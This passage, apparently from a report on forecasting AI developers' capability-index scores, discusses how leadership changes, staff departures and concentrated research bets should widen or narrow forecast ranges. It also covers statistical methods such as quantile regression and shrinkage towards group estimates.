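An ordinary forecast range, made without news of the hiring, would still have included Meta's result. A forecaster in July 2025 who started from Meta's score of 133.0, added the previous year's average gain of 14.2 points and used that year's standard deviation of 6.1 would have given an 80 percent interval of about 139 to 155 for July 2026. Meta scored 154.3. The hiring may have been a reason to expect a higher score from Meta, but this result alone does not prove that the range should have been wider.

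Meta followed with Muse Wonder in October 2026. It scored 1,659 on a test of office work by AI agents, compared with 1,609 for Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). On Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, however, Muse Wonder scored 44 to Gemini 4 Carbon's 59. Meta had recovered from Llama 4 but had not caught up with the leaders in general capability.

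### Google in 2026 and the problem of reverse causation

Two departures from Google DeepMind drew wide attention in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who had helped build Google's early chatbot LaMDA, left for OpenAI. Google had brought him back only in 2024, through a reported $2.7 billion deal with his start-up, Character.ai. Within 48 hours John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins with AI, announced that he was joining Anthropic. David Silver, a leading expert on reinforcement learning, had already left to found a company.

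On August 5, Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind since co-founding it, became its chair, and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over. The two original technical co-leads of Gemini, Google's main family of models, left to found a start-up, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026).

The dates rule out the departures as the main explanation for Google's weak position at the end of July, though someone who knew only these events and Google's score at the time might have blamed the departures.

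| Date in 2026 | Event | Google's best ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| February | Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 |
| April | Co-founder Sergey Brin urges DeepMind to move faster | 154.6 |
| June 18–20 | Shazeer and Jumper announce their departures | 154.6 |
| August 5 | Hassabis becomes chair and the Gemini co-leads leave | 154.6 |
| Mid-August | Google releases Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 |
| September 30 | Google introduces Gemini 4 Argon | 166 |

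Google's best score on the index had stalled well before the June departures. It had not moved for four months when Shazeer announced that he was leaving, and at its recent pace the frontier would have gained nearly 5 points in that time. FutureSearch cites an edition of the index in which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156 and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash 155, compared with 161 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had already scored 154.0 in one edition published by Epoch AI.

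Weak results may instead have helped cause the upheaval. People familiar with Google's plans told Reuters (via The Business Times) that by August the company had delayed its new flagship model two months because it trailed competitors in coding and other areas. They also linked the change of leadership to Google's effort to regain the lead. If poor results lead to departures and new management, comparing developers with and without such events will make the events look more harmful than they are.

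A change of priorities could also cause both a departure and a better model. Kahn describes a sense that science had become less important at DeepMind than it was before ChatGPT, and The Business Times reports that Brin was urging key staff to concentrate on Gemini. Such a shift could push out a scientist like Jumper while improving Gemini, and anyone who looked only at the departure would wrongly expect it to set Gemini back.

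Gemini 4 was a large improvement on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Argon model scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, 23 points above 3.1 Pro and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It was Google's first model above the smaller Flash class in more than seven months. Four weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 points, although it trailed Claude Opus 5.5 on coding.

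*The Epoch Brief* of October 23, 2026, by Mantell and Stewart, put Argon at 166 on the ECI, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which brought Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February. The increase from 154.6 in July is only approximate because the two scores come from different editions of the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Fable 5.1 at 164, 2 points lower than in October.

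Argon appeared eight weeks after Kavukcuoglu took over, and developing a leading model takes much longer than that, so neither the departures nor the new leadership can have affected it much. The people who left in June and August probably contributed a good deal to it. Models that Google starts under the new leadership will give better evidence of the effects of these changes, though the study of star scientists suggests that some losses may take years to appear.

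Google first gave Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). Carbon was also available only to selected users in late October. A forecast of Google's best publicly available model would have had a different result from a forecast of its best announced model.

### Routine turnover, a lost team and one person in control

Large developers lose staff all the time, though news stories often treat any departure as a sign of trouble. If a developer lost a tenth of its research labour and didn't replace it, progress would slow by about 6 percent under the same formula, which would reduce an expected gain of 14 points in a year by 0.8 points. Most developers replace the people they lose, so routine turnover does not justify changing the range.

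AI may be making ordinary departures even less damaging. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. If agents do more of the routine work, losing an average engineer should matter less, though losing one of the few people who decide which experiments to run could still matter a lot.

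When a whole team leaves, it takes unwritten knowledge that the remaining staff cannot easily replace. If the team joins another developer, the move also affects the two developers in opposite ways. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a move that would lower the first developer's score by 6 points and raise the second's by 3. If each score otherwise has a standard deviation of 5, this possibility raises the first's standard deviation to 5.5 and the second's to 5.1. The standard deviation of the gap between them rises more, from 7.1 to 7.9. The uncertainty about which developer will be ahead is therefore greater than either developer's range suggests.

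One person's control of a company matters to forecasters mainly because of what that person might do next. Zuckerberg was able to respond to Llama 4 by spending billions on a new laboratory within three months, whereas a company whose leaders had to agree might have moved more slowly or spent less. The same freedom could equally have led to an expensive failure. Forecasters should therefore watch for large decisions by such leaders and treat each as a possible scenario, rather than permanently widen the range of capabilities they forecast.

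The three AI cases also involved different kinds of leadership change. OpenAI's board forced out Altman, but he returned. Meta put an outsider in charge of a new strategy, and Google promoted a deputy while the previous leader stayed on as chair. The company studies suggest that Meta's change should have widened the range most and Google's least.

### Retention figures

A retention rate should give the share of a defined group who still work for the developer after a stated period. The figure is hard to interpret if either the group or the period is missing. If a large share of a rapidly growing developer's staff joined recently, the developer may have few departures, or it may be losing experienced people and replacing them with new ones.

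A developer's total staff numbers don't show how many people joined or left. A developer that grows from 1,000 to 1,500 people in a year may have hired 500 and lost nobody, or hired 800 and lost 300. Epoch AI's database of AI companies includes staff numbers, and the group also keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. The postings show which skills a developer is looking for, but not how many posts it fills or how many people it has lost.

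Anyone can use a paper's author list to check how many of its researchers have left a company. Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama model had 14 authors, and Business Insider found in May 2025 that only 3 still worked at Meta. Two of the others had left in 2023 to help found Mistral.

Meta had its best relative year after some of those departures, which makes it harder to attribute the failure of Llama 4 to them. It gained 15.4 points in 2023–24, more than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The count also covers only one small team, and the people who write the first paper on a model may not be the ones the developer needs for the fourth version. It would be more useful to count the technical leaders named on each developer's latest model report and check every six months who remains. No such series exists for all the leading developers, so their staff turnover can't yet be compared with their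 yearly gains.

### Signs to record in advance

After a surprising result, people can nearly always find a departure or a new appointment to explain it. A forecaster can avoid such after-the-fact explanations by writing down the following signs, with dates, before the next model appears. The suggested adjustments are judgements, based mostly on evidence from ordinary companies.

- Changes at the top: record whether the old leader left voluntarily and whether the successor is an insider. A forced change, or an outsider with a new strategy, could justify raising the standard deviation by up to a fifth for a year or two. A promoted deputy justifies little or no increase.
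- Control: record whether a founder is in charge, who else can block a decision, and any change in either. Do not widen the range for founder control that already existed during the years used to measure the usual spread.
- Group departures: count the technical leaders who leave within three months and note how many go to the same place. If a whole team seems likely to leave, create a separate scenario and adjust the forecast for the developer that would receive it.
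- Individual departures: record the person's current project, not just their reputation. Leave the range alone unless the project clearly depends on that person.
- Large hiring efforts: record when the new team starts work. Meta needed about nine months to release its first model from the new laboratory, so such a team may change a one-year forecast but have little effect on a forecast for the next three months.
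- Earlier results: record the developer's best score, the months since it last improved and any reported delays on the day of each event. A later comparison should be with developers that had stalled for just as long but kept their leaders and staff.

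## Concentrated research bets

The biggest decisions that founders and new leaders make are often about which research methods get most of the chips and the best people. Putting nearly everything into one unproven method widens the range of results a developer could reach in a year. It is harder to predict which developers will make such a bet, or how soon rivals will match a successful one. Most rivals reached the level of OpenAI's first reasoning models within ten months.

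### One large project or four smaller ones

Suppose a developer's routine work should bring it to 159 on the ECI in a year, with a standard deviation of 3. It can also spend its whole budget for new research on one project with an even chance of adding 10 points, or divide the budget among four projects that each have an even chance of adding 2.5. A failed project adds nothing, so the mean forecast is 164 either way.

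| Use of the research budget | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of 170 or more | Chance below 158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large project | 164 | 5.8 | 18% | 18% |
| Four independent projects | 164 | 3.9 | 6% | 6% |
| Four projects with a correlation of 0.5 | 164 | 5.0 | 12% | 12% |

There is a 50 percent chance that the projects in the bottom row all succeed or fail together, perhaps because they rely on the same training data. Otherwise, their outcomes are independent. For n equal projects with correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the research part is that of one large project multiplied by √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). With a correlation of 0.5, dividing the budget among more projects cannot reduce the standard deviation below about 71 percent of that for one large project.

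A large bet also changes the shape of the forecast. With one project, the most likely scores are near 159 and 169, and the chance of landing within 2 points of the 164 mean is only 15 percent, compared with 27 percent for a normal curve with the same standard deviation. A forecast for a bet like this therefore needs two separate scenarios.

Dividing the budget can change the average. If small tests can show which of four methods works, and any working method then gives the developer the full 10 points, the developer has a 94 percent chance of success. Its mean forecast rises to 168.4 and its chance of reaching 170 rises to 35 percent, even though its range is narrower than with one project. If the methods work only at full scale, like the technique in Davidson's example, splitting the budget produces no gain and the developer stays near 159.

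### Why a developer that is behind may gamble

A developer's position in the race could affect which of these plans it prefers. For example, a developer 8 points behind a leader that is certain to gain 14 must gain 22 to catch up. Proven methods that add 14 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, give it a 0.4 percent chance of doing so. An unproven method that adds only 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 8, gives it an 11 percent chance. For a developer 8 points ahead of a rival that is certain to gain 14, choosing the unproven method over the proven ones cuts the chance of keeping the lead from 99.6 to 77 percent.

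Economists have worked out when this reasoning holds over a long race. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007), two players can change the variance of the gap between them but not its average. Patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both take risks when they are close together, and one of them soon becomes dominant.

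Cabral and Anderson's working paper *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (2004) models rewards that rise with a player's lead but have an upper and a lower limit. A player near the upper limit has little to win and much to lose, while the opposite is true for a player near the lower limit.

Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, lets the choice affect the average as well. Each player's progress k follows the equation

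dk = (1 + aπ) dt + aσ dw

where a is 0 for the safe action and 1 for the risky one, π is the average advantage of the risky action, σ is the size of its random swings and dw is random noise. Only the player in front can win the prize. If both play safe, they advance at the same speed and the gap never closes, so the follower takes the risky action even when π is negative. Beyond a certain gap, it gives up. When the risky action is moderately better than the safe one on average, the leader also gambles if the follower is close to giving up, hoping to force it out.

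Developers can also choose different research directions. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two laboratories with fixed budgets that choose between two research paths. If they choose the same path, they succeed or fail together, which favours the leader. The laggard therefore tends to choose the other path even if it is slightly less promising, and falls further behind on average. If one path is much better, both laboratories choose it.

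These models have only two players, a limit Cabral considers quite important, but AI development has many competitors. A sailor leading a two-boat race can match the other boat's moves, while a larger race calls for more complicated tactics. Unlike the players in these models, AI developers can also earn money without being first, and they can raise their budgets, as Meta did after Llama 4.

The largest difference from Cabral's model is that its players choose at the same time, while a developer can wait to see what works and copy it. Cabral conjectures that a laggard who could observe the leader's choice first would offset some of the leader's tendency to pull away. For such a laggard, copying may be a better way to catch up than gambling.

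The yearly ECI gains don't show that developers further behind have less predictable results. In 2025–26, the gains of the three developers that started furthest behind (Meta, Mistral and Moonshot) differed from the average gain by a mean of 6.0 points, compared with 3.8 for the other six. In 2024–25, the mean difference was smaller for the three furthest behind (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google), at 4.3 points, than for the other four, at 5.5. Until a clearer pattern appears, a forecaster has no reason to widen a developer's range just because that developer is behind.

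### Scientists with freedom to fail

The best evidence on deliberate risk-taking comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its scientists change direction. The NIH grants had short review cycles, fixed deliverables and little tolerance of failure at renewal. Azoulay and his coauthors weighted the NIH group to resemble the HHMI group and measured how each group's output changed over time.

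The Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact articles at a much higher rate and moved into new lines of research. They also produced more failures, meaning articles cited less than anything they had published before their appointment. One would expect more of both outcomes if freedom to fail leads people to take bigger risks.

Nintil, a blog about science and its funding, calls the effect on high-impact work huge and perhaps too good to be true. It also says the scheme would probably not work as well on a larger scale, because the institute concentrates on a narrow elite. Leading AI developers also recruit from a small elite, so this concern may matter less for them.

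A more serious problem is that the study counted every article, while a developer's ECI score depends only on its best model. If a developer runs many risky projects and one succeeds, the failures don't affect its score. Freedom to fail would then mostly widen the upper half of the developer's range. It would widen the lower half only if the next leading model depended on a project that failed.

### How quickly rivals caught up with reasoning models

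When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024, its best earlier model scored about 1 point less than the record holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Anderson and Cabral's model, rivals this close may both choose risky strategies.

OpenAI had not bet only on reasoning. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI classes as a non-reasoning model. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, 5 points less than o1 had scored ten weeks earlier. That gap is a rough measure of how much reasoning added to OpenAI's capabilities at the time, and it is about one standard deviation of the gain in an ordinary year.

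The method seems to have produced a larger gain for the industry. Epoch AI estimated progress at 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 without, using 13 record-setting reasoning models and the 10 non-reasoning models that were the best of their kind.

Reasoning may not explain all the difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight possible curves predicted later results on four measures of capability. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the four. But within the same few months, developers also began to use more computing power when running models and more reinforcement learning in training. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, and the fourth showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the change came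 in April 2024, five months before o1-preview.

The September list shows how long each rival took to match OpenAI's early reasoning models. The first column measures time from the release of o1-mini, which scored 136.6, and the second from the release of o1, which scored 142.7.

| Developer | Months to reach o1-mini's score | Months to reach o1's score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| Anthropic | 5.4 | 5.1 |
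| Google | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| xAI | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Alibaba | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Moonshot | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Meta | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| Mistral | 19.5 | Not reached |

These times measure how long models took to match o1-mini's score, which they could do without copying its method. GPT-4.5, for example, passed that score although it is not a reasoning model. But DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic clearly adopted the method, since all three had released reasoning models by the end of February 2025.

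Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record from o1 after a little over three months. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that this was the second-longest lead on the index, after GPT-4's lead of about a year. The typical record-holder since February 2024 has lasted about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder. These leads are for individual models, and developers often beat their own records. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 record-setting reasoning models, so it kept an advantage even after other developers had learned the method.

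### From one developer's gain to a common shock

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) examines whether competition leads rivals to choose projects that are too similar. Copying also makes rivals' projects similar, and it means that one developer's discovery can raise the others' capabilities too. The next table concerns five developers, each with an independent 10 percent chance of finding a method worth 8 points during the year. The figures include only this method's effect, and a developer that has already copied the method gains nothing from a second discovery of it.

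| Effect of the new method | Nobody copies | Everyone copies within the year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain for each developer | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Standard deviation for one developer | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Standard deviation for the average of all five | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Standard deviation of the gap between two developers | 3.4 | 0 |

If developers copy the method, each has a 41 percent chance of benefiting, because any of the five might discover it. This widens the range for a single developer. The uncertainty about the whole group more than triples, but the method no longer affects who is ahead.

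The gains of 2024–25 look like the result of a method that developers partly copied from one another. If a forecaster had expected every developer to repeat the earlier gain of 6 points, about two-thirds of the squared error would have come from underestimating the average gain by 8.2 points, and the rest from differences between developers.

Most of those differences were between developers that had caught up and developers that hadn't. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all passed o1-mini's score by July 2025, and their gains had a standard deviation of only 2.6 points, little more than measurement error would produce. Meta and Mistral had not passed it, and gained 4.1 and 7.8 points. Grouping developers by the level they reached makes the gains within each group look more similar, so 2.6 points is too low to use as a general estimate.

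Once one developer has shown that a method works, a forecaster should raise the central forecast for its rivals too. For a one-year forecast, it matters how long those rivals take to catch up. A rival that needs four months will have most of the year left to build on the method, while one that needs ten may barely have released its first version by the end. Rivals still seem to catch up quickly. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

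### DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4

DeepSeek and Meta made very different technical bets in early 2025. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train its V3 model to reason at length. The result, R1, came out 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher. If the training had failed, DeepSeek would still have had V3. DeepSeek also took less risk than OpenAI had, because o1 had already shown that such models could work.

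Meta rebuilt its main line of models with Llama 4. It used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text, and trained the model on text and images together.

Llama 4 Maverick scored almost the same as DeepSeek's V3, so Meta seems to have had about as good a base for a reasoning model. But in April 2025 it had not yet released one. R1 and Llama 4 show that a developer can stay far behind a rival for a year or more when it is slow to adopt a common method. Both are famous because of how they turned out, so they can't show that adding a stage to an existing model is generally safer than rebuilding it.

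### FutureSearch's ranges for six new laboratories

Some new laboratories have made more concentrated bets than the established developers, and they have no earlier leading models to fall back on. FutureSearch forecast when each of six such laboratories would first have a frontier model. Its ranges appear to be 80 percent intervals, because it describes the upper end of one as the 90th percentile and the lower end of another as the 10th.

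| Laboratory and founder | Main bet | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | A very small team, with no products | Nov 2027 | Apr 2031 | Jul 2039 |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | Open-weight models and rapid hiring | Jun 2028 | Oct 2031 | Never |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | Selling tools and mid-tier models first | Jul 2028 | Jan 2032 | Jun 2041 |
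| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Learning from experience instead of human data | Aug 2029 | Oct 2036 | Never |
| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | Automating research, probably with others' models | Jun 2029 | Jan 2038 | Never |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | Models of the world instead of language models | Sep 2030 | Jun 2039 | Never |

"Never" in the last column means that FutureSearch sees at least a 10 percent chance that the laboratory will not get there at all.

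FutureSearch's ranges are judgements based on each laboratory's money, chips, hiring and strategy, not on a formula or a record of past errors. Safe Superintelligence has the earliest median because it has raised about $8 billion and has a deal with Nvidia that the companies say will increase its computing power tenfold. Thinking Machines expects to have more computing power but has a later median, partly because its first model, Inkling, ranked only thirteenth on Artificial Analysis' index.

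The unusual research bets have later dates, but their ranges are not much wider in proportion. Counted from August 2026, when Dean founded Discovery Loop, the median wait for a frontier model is 2.8 to 3.7 times the 10th-percentile wait at the first three laboratories in the table and 3.1 to 4.0 times at the other three. The groups differ more clearly in their chance of outright failure. The upper end of the range is "never" for all three in the later group and for one of the first three.

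FutureSearch uses "frontier model" more loosely than Epoch AI does. A laboratory that releases models must have one in the top five on a recognised index to qualify. A laboratory that doesn't release models, such as Safe Superintelligence, qualifies if reporting and independent experts credibly establish that it has a model of that class. The top-five test is looser than requiring first place, but it can still be strict. On the ECI list of September 1, 2026, the top five models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so even Google had no frontier model by that standard.

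The test may also miss other kinds of success. LeCun argues that language models will not lead to human-level AI, and a leaderboard of text tasks might not measure what AMI Labs builds. If language models stopped improving, the established developers would all be set back, while a laboratory with a different method might gain. A planner who follows the whole industry should therefore record which bets depend on the same assumption.

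These date ranges show when a laboratory might reach a given level, so they cannot stand in for the range of levels it might reach in one year. If the target level is rising, a small difference in the laboratory's yearly gains can change the date by years. Thinking Machines' best model on the September list was about 9 points below fifth place. If fifth place rises by 14 points a year, a laboratory that gains 17 a year will reach it in three years, but one that gains 15 will need nine. After one year, the two would be only 2 points apart, much less than the usual standard deviation of 5 to 6.

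The forecast for Safe Superintelligence gives only one near-term figure, a chance of about 10 percent that the laboratory will have a frontier model by November 2027. It doesn't indicate whether the laboratory's best model in a year is more likely to be 5 or 30 points short of the frontier.

Nobody can score the six ranges yet, because the earliest lower end is almost a year away. If Safe Superintelligence has no frontier model by then, that will be little evidence about whether its range was well judged, because FutureSearch considered that outcome 90 percent likely. FutureSearch's other forecasts for the same laboratories come due sooner. They cover senior hires from the three largest developers by August 2027, and computing power and capital at the end of 2028. Even if those 80 percent intervals are well calibrated and independent, there is only a 26 percent chance that all six results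 for a given question will fall within them, so one or two misses would not show that the ranges were too narrow.

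## Combining the evidence into a range for one developer

A forecaster can start from the measured spread of past gains and adjust it for the developer's compute, staff and research bets, and for any export controls it faces. Economists have statistical methods for estimating such adjustments, but the AI record is too short to use them, so for now forecasters must rely on judgement.

### Seven steps from an outcome to quantiles

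1. Fix the outcome and the date. An example is the ECI score of the developer's best publicly released model on July 31, 2027, with all scores taken from one edition of the index.
2. Set a central forecast. The developer's current score plus the group's average gain is a sensible start, because a developer's own last gain was a poor guide to its next one.
3. Start from the historical spread, a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points a year.
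4. Multiply that standard deviation by a factor for each predictor. A factor above 1 widens the range and one below 1 narrows it.
5. Add separate scenarios, each with its own probability, for events that would put the result far from the central forecast, such as no major release or a breakthrough.
6. Allow for common shocks, which the historical spread leaves out.
7. Write down the quantiles, for example the 5th, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles, and the reason for each adjustment.

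The US Federal Reserve has used a shorter version of this procedure since 2007. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) explains that the Fed publishes the typical size of forecasters' errors over the past 20 years. Each member of its policy committee then judges whether the uncertainty around their own forecast is higher than that, lower or about the same, and whether the risks are greater on the upside or the downside. A band of one typical error on either side of the median forecast should contain about 70 percent of outcomes.

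Reifschneider and Tulip found that different forecasters were about equally accurate, which made it reasonable to pool their errors. Their estimates of uncertainty depended on the years in the sample, and those for growth and unemployment were much larger once the data included the 2008 financial crisis. A range based on only two good years of AI data could be too narrow for the same reason.

The Federal Reserve's experience gives less support to adjusting the range by judgement. Reifschneider and Tulip cite an analysis of the Bank of England's forecasts that questions whether its judgements about lopsided risks were accurate. They still think such judgements are worth publishing, because they help to explain policy decisions. A forecaster who wants an accurate range should keep these adjustments small.

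### A model for the logarithm of the standard deviation

With enough data, a forecaster could estimate the factors in step 4. The usual model has one equation for the average and another for the spread:

gain = γ₀ + γ₁x₁ + … + γₖxₖ + σε

ln σ = δ₀ + δ₁x₁ + … + δₖxₖ

Here the x's are the predictors, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is the developer's own standard deviation. The logarithm keeps σ positive and makes each predictor's effect a multiplier. Suppose x₁ is 1 for developers with a new leader from outside and 0 for the others. If δ₁ is 0.18, a new outside leader multiplies σ by e^0.18, or about 1.2. *Adaptive Ridge Approach to Heteroscedastic Regression* (Ho and Masuda, 2024) traces the model to work by Harvey in 1976.

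The same fact can appear in both equations. One that only lowers the average has a negative γ and a δ of zero.

A mistake in the equation for the average can also distort estimates of the spread. Jeanselme, Palma and Barrett simulated medical records with known true effects in *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models* (2025). When they left a relevant predictor out of the equation for the average, the estimates of spread were biased, even though the equation for the spread was correct. Leaving a relevant predictor out of the equation for the spread made estimates of the average less precise but did not bias them.

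Mistral shows how this could happen with AI developers. It gained 6.4 points less than the average in 2024–25 and 5.7 points less in 2025–26, but its own two gains differed by only 0.6 points. A model that assumes every developer makes the average gain would have a large error for Mistral in both years, which would make Mistral look unpredictable. A lower central forecast might fit it better than a wider range.

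### Growth-at-risk

The model above widens or narrows both halves of the range together. Some predictors, such as a lease the owner can cancel, should mainly affect one half. Quantile regression handles such cases by fitting a separate line for each quantile.

The best-known example is *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019), which predicted the whole distribution of US economic growth from current growth and financial conditions. Its measure of financial conditions combines 105 indicators and rises when credit is harder to get. Economists now use "growth-at-risk" for the 5th percentile of such a forecast, the level that growth should fall below only one time in 20.

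For a chosen quantile τ, the method picks the coefficients β that minimise the total of these penalties over all past observations:

penalty = τ × (y − xβ) if the outcome y is above the line xβ

penalty = (1 − τ) × (xβ − y) if it is below

For the 10th percentile, an outcome one point above the line adds 0.1 to the total penalty, and an outcome one point below adds 0.9. The penalty is therefore smallest when the line is low enough that only about 10 percent of outcomes fall beneath it. Liberty Street Economics' *Vulnerable Growth* (2018), a summary by the same economists, shows that the line for the 5th percentile of growth falls much more steeply than the others as financial conditions tighten.

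Tighter conditions lowered the median and widened the spread. These effects cancelled out near the top of the range, so the upper quantiles hardly moved. In a normal distribution, the 5th and 95th percentiles lie about 1.6 standard deviations from the median. If the median falls by 1.6 points and the standard deviation rises by 1 point, the 95th percentile stays about the same and the 5th falls by about 3.2 points. A forecaster who followed only the average would have underestimated how much worse the bad outcomes had become.

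In the earlier staff-report version, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016) checked the result in several ways. They smoothed the quantiles into one curve, a skewed t-distribution, whose four parameters set its centre, width, lopsidedness and thickness of tails. They also fitted the simpler model with a logarithm, using the variance instead of the standard deviation, and found the same pattern. To imitate forecasting in real time, they began in 1993 with only the data up to 1992 and added one quarter at a time. These quantiles were almost identical to those from the full sample, although for most of that period the data did not yet include the 2008 crisis. The forecasts were well calibrated in the lower quantiles but less so in the middle.

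Other economists doubt that these forecasts give much warning. Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) examined 13 advanced economies in *When Is Growth at Risk?* and found that they could estimate only the average of future growth with any precision. No predictor gave a reliable early warning of a very bad outcome. Financial conditions worsen at about the same time as the rest of the economy, so financial data added little to ordinary economic data. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, models with financial data indicated the direction of growth sooner, but none came close to predicting the size of the fall.

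This criticism suggests that predictors of spread among AI developers may be hard to find. Adrian and colleagues had about 170 quarters of US data and their critics had data from a dozen more countries, yet they still disagree about whether one well-measured predictor helps forecast the lower tail.

### Shrinking a developer's record towards the group's

A third method needs less data. It estimates a developer's spread as a weighted average of its own record and the group's:

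σᵢ² = (n × sᵢ² + m × s²) / (n + m)

Here sᵢ is the typical distance of developer i's gains from the average gain, n is the number of yearly gains for that developer, s is the standard deviation for the whole group, and m is the weight on the group, in years. A large m suits a group whose members are about equally predictable.

The next table uses the gains of 2024–25 and 2025–26, so n is 2. It sets s at 5.5 and m at 10. The weight of 10 is a judgement. It is equivalent to assuming that developers' true standard deviations typically differ by about a quarter, which is slightly more than the effect of founders in studies of ordinary companies.

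| Developer | Own record (points) | After shrinking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| OpenAI | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Google | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Mistral | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Meta | 9.3 | 6.3 |

Meta looks four times as unpredictable as DeepSeek on its own record, but its standard deviation is less than a quarter larger than DeepSeek's after shrinking. Shrinking removes most of the difference because two yearly gains contain so little information. If gains follow a normal curve, Meta's observed standard deviation of 9.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 5 to 58.

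Pooling has worked well where records are much longer. *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (2026) forecast the worst outcomes for economic growth in a group of countries, using quarterly data from 1979. Estimating all the countries together reduced the average forecast loss in the lower tail by about 34 percent compared with estimating each one separately, and improved the forecasts for every country.

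### Why twenty developer-years are too few

The table of yearly ECI gains has 20 entries, with 4 for 2023–24, 7 for 2024–25 and 9 for 2025–26. To see whether that is enough to estimate a predictor's effect, suppose the yearly gains of developers with some trait have a standard deviation 1.5 times as large as those of other developers. That would be a much bigger effect than any measured in studies of ordinary companies.

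Statisticians compare the spread of two groups by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their standard deviations, a measure described in *One dataset, four meta-analyses*. The sampling variance of the logarithm of one group's standard deviation is about n/(2(n − 1)²), where n is the number of observations. The term appears in a longer formula in *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials*. For two groups of equal size, the standard error of the log ratio is therefore

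√n / (n − 1)

The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. An 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level requires an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. The standard error can therefore be at most 0.145, which requires about 50 observations in each group.

If the 20 developer-years split evenly into two groups of 10, the standard error is 0.35 and the chance of detecting the difference is only about 20 percent. A forecaster could reliably detect a difference only if it were about 2.7-fold or larger. At nine new gains a year, the record would reach 100 in about nine years.

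Even this is optimistic. The 20 gains are not independent, because they come from nine developers and the scores share one statistical model. Few traits split the developers evenly. For example, founders run at least seven of the nine. Using quarterly gains would add data points but little information, since a developer's best score often stays the same for months and then jumps.

The problem is worse with several predictors. With five, the model for the logarithm has 12 coefficients to estimate from 20 gains. In a quantile regression for the 10th percentile, only about two of the 20 gains would lie below the line, and one of them might be Meta's in 2024–25. By comparison, Jeanselme and colleagues ran their simulations with 100 to 1,000 patients and an average of 5 to 20 observations for each. *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* (2025) tests its method for extreme quantiles on simulated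 samples of 150 and 300.

Of the three methods, only shrinking the estimate for one developer towards the group's figure works with the present record, and it works by keeping the estimate very close to that figure.

### Two developers with the same central forecast

Suppose two developers each expect a gain of 13 points over the next year, and the base spread is 5.5. Developer A has kept its leaders and divides its research among several methods. Developer B has just appointed an outsider with a new strategy and has put most of its research into one family of methods.

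| Adjustment (all judgements) | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute supply | 1 | 1 |
| Change of leadership | 1 | 1.2 |
| Research bets | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Combined multiplier | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 4.4 | 8.25 |

The 1.2 is the upper end of what studies of ordinary companies suggest after a forced change of chief executive. No measurement supports the 0.8 or the 1.25, which are included to illustrate the arithmetic. The evidence so far would justify smaller adjustments.

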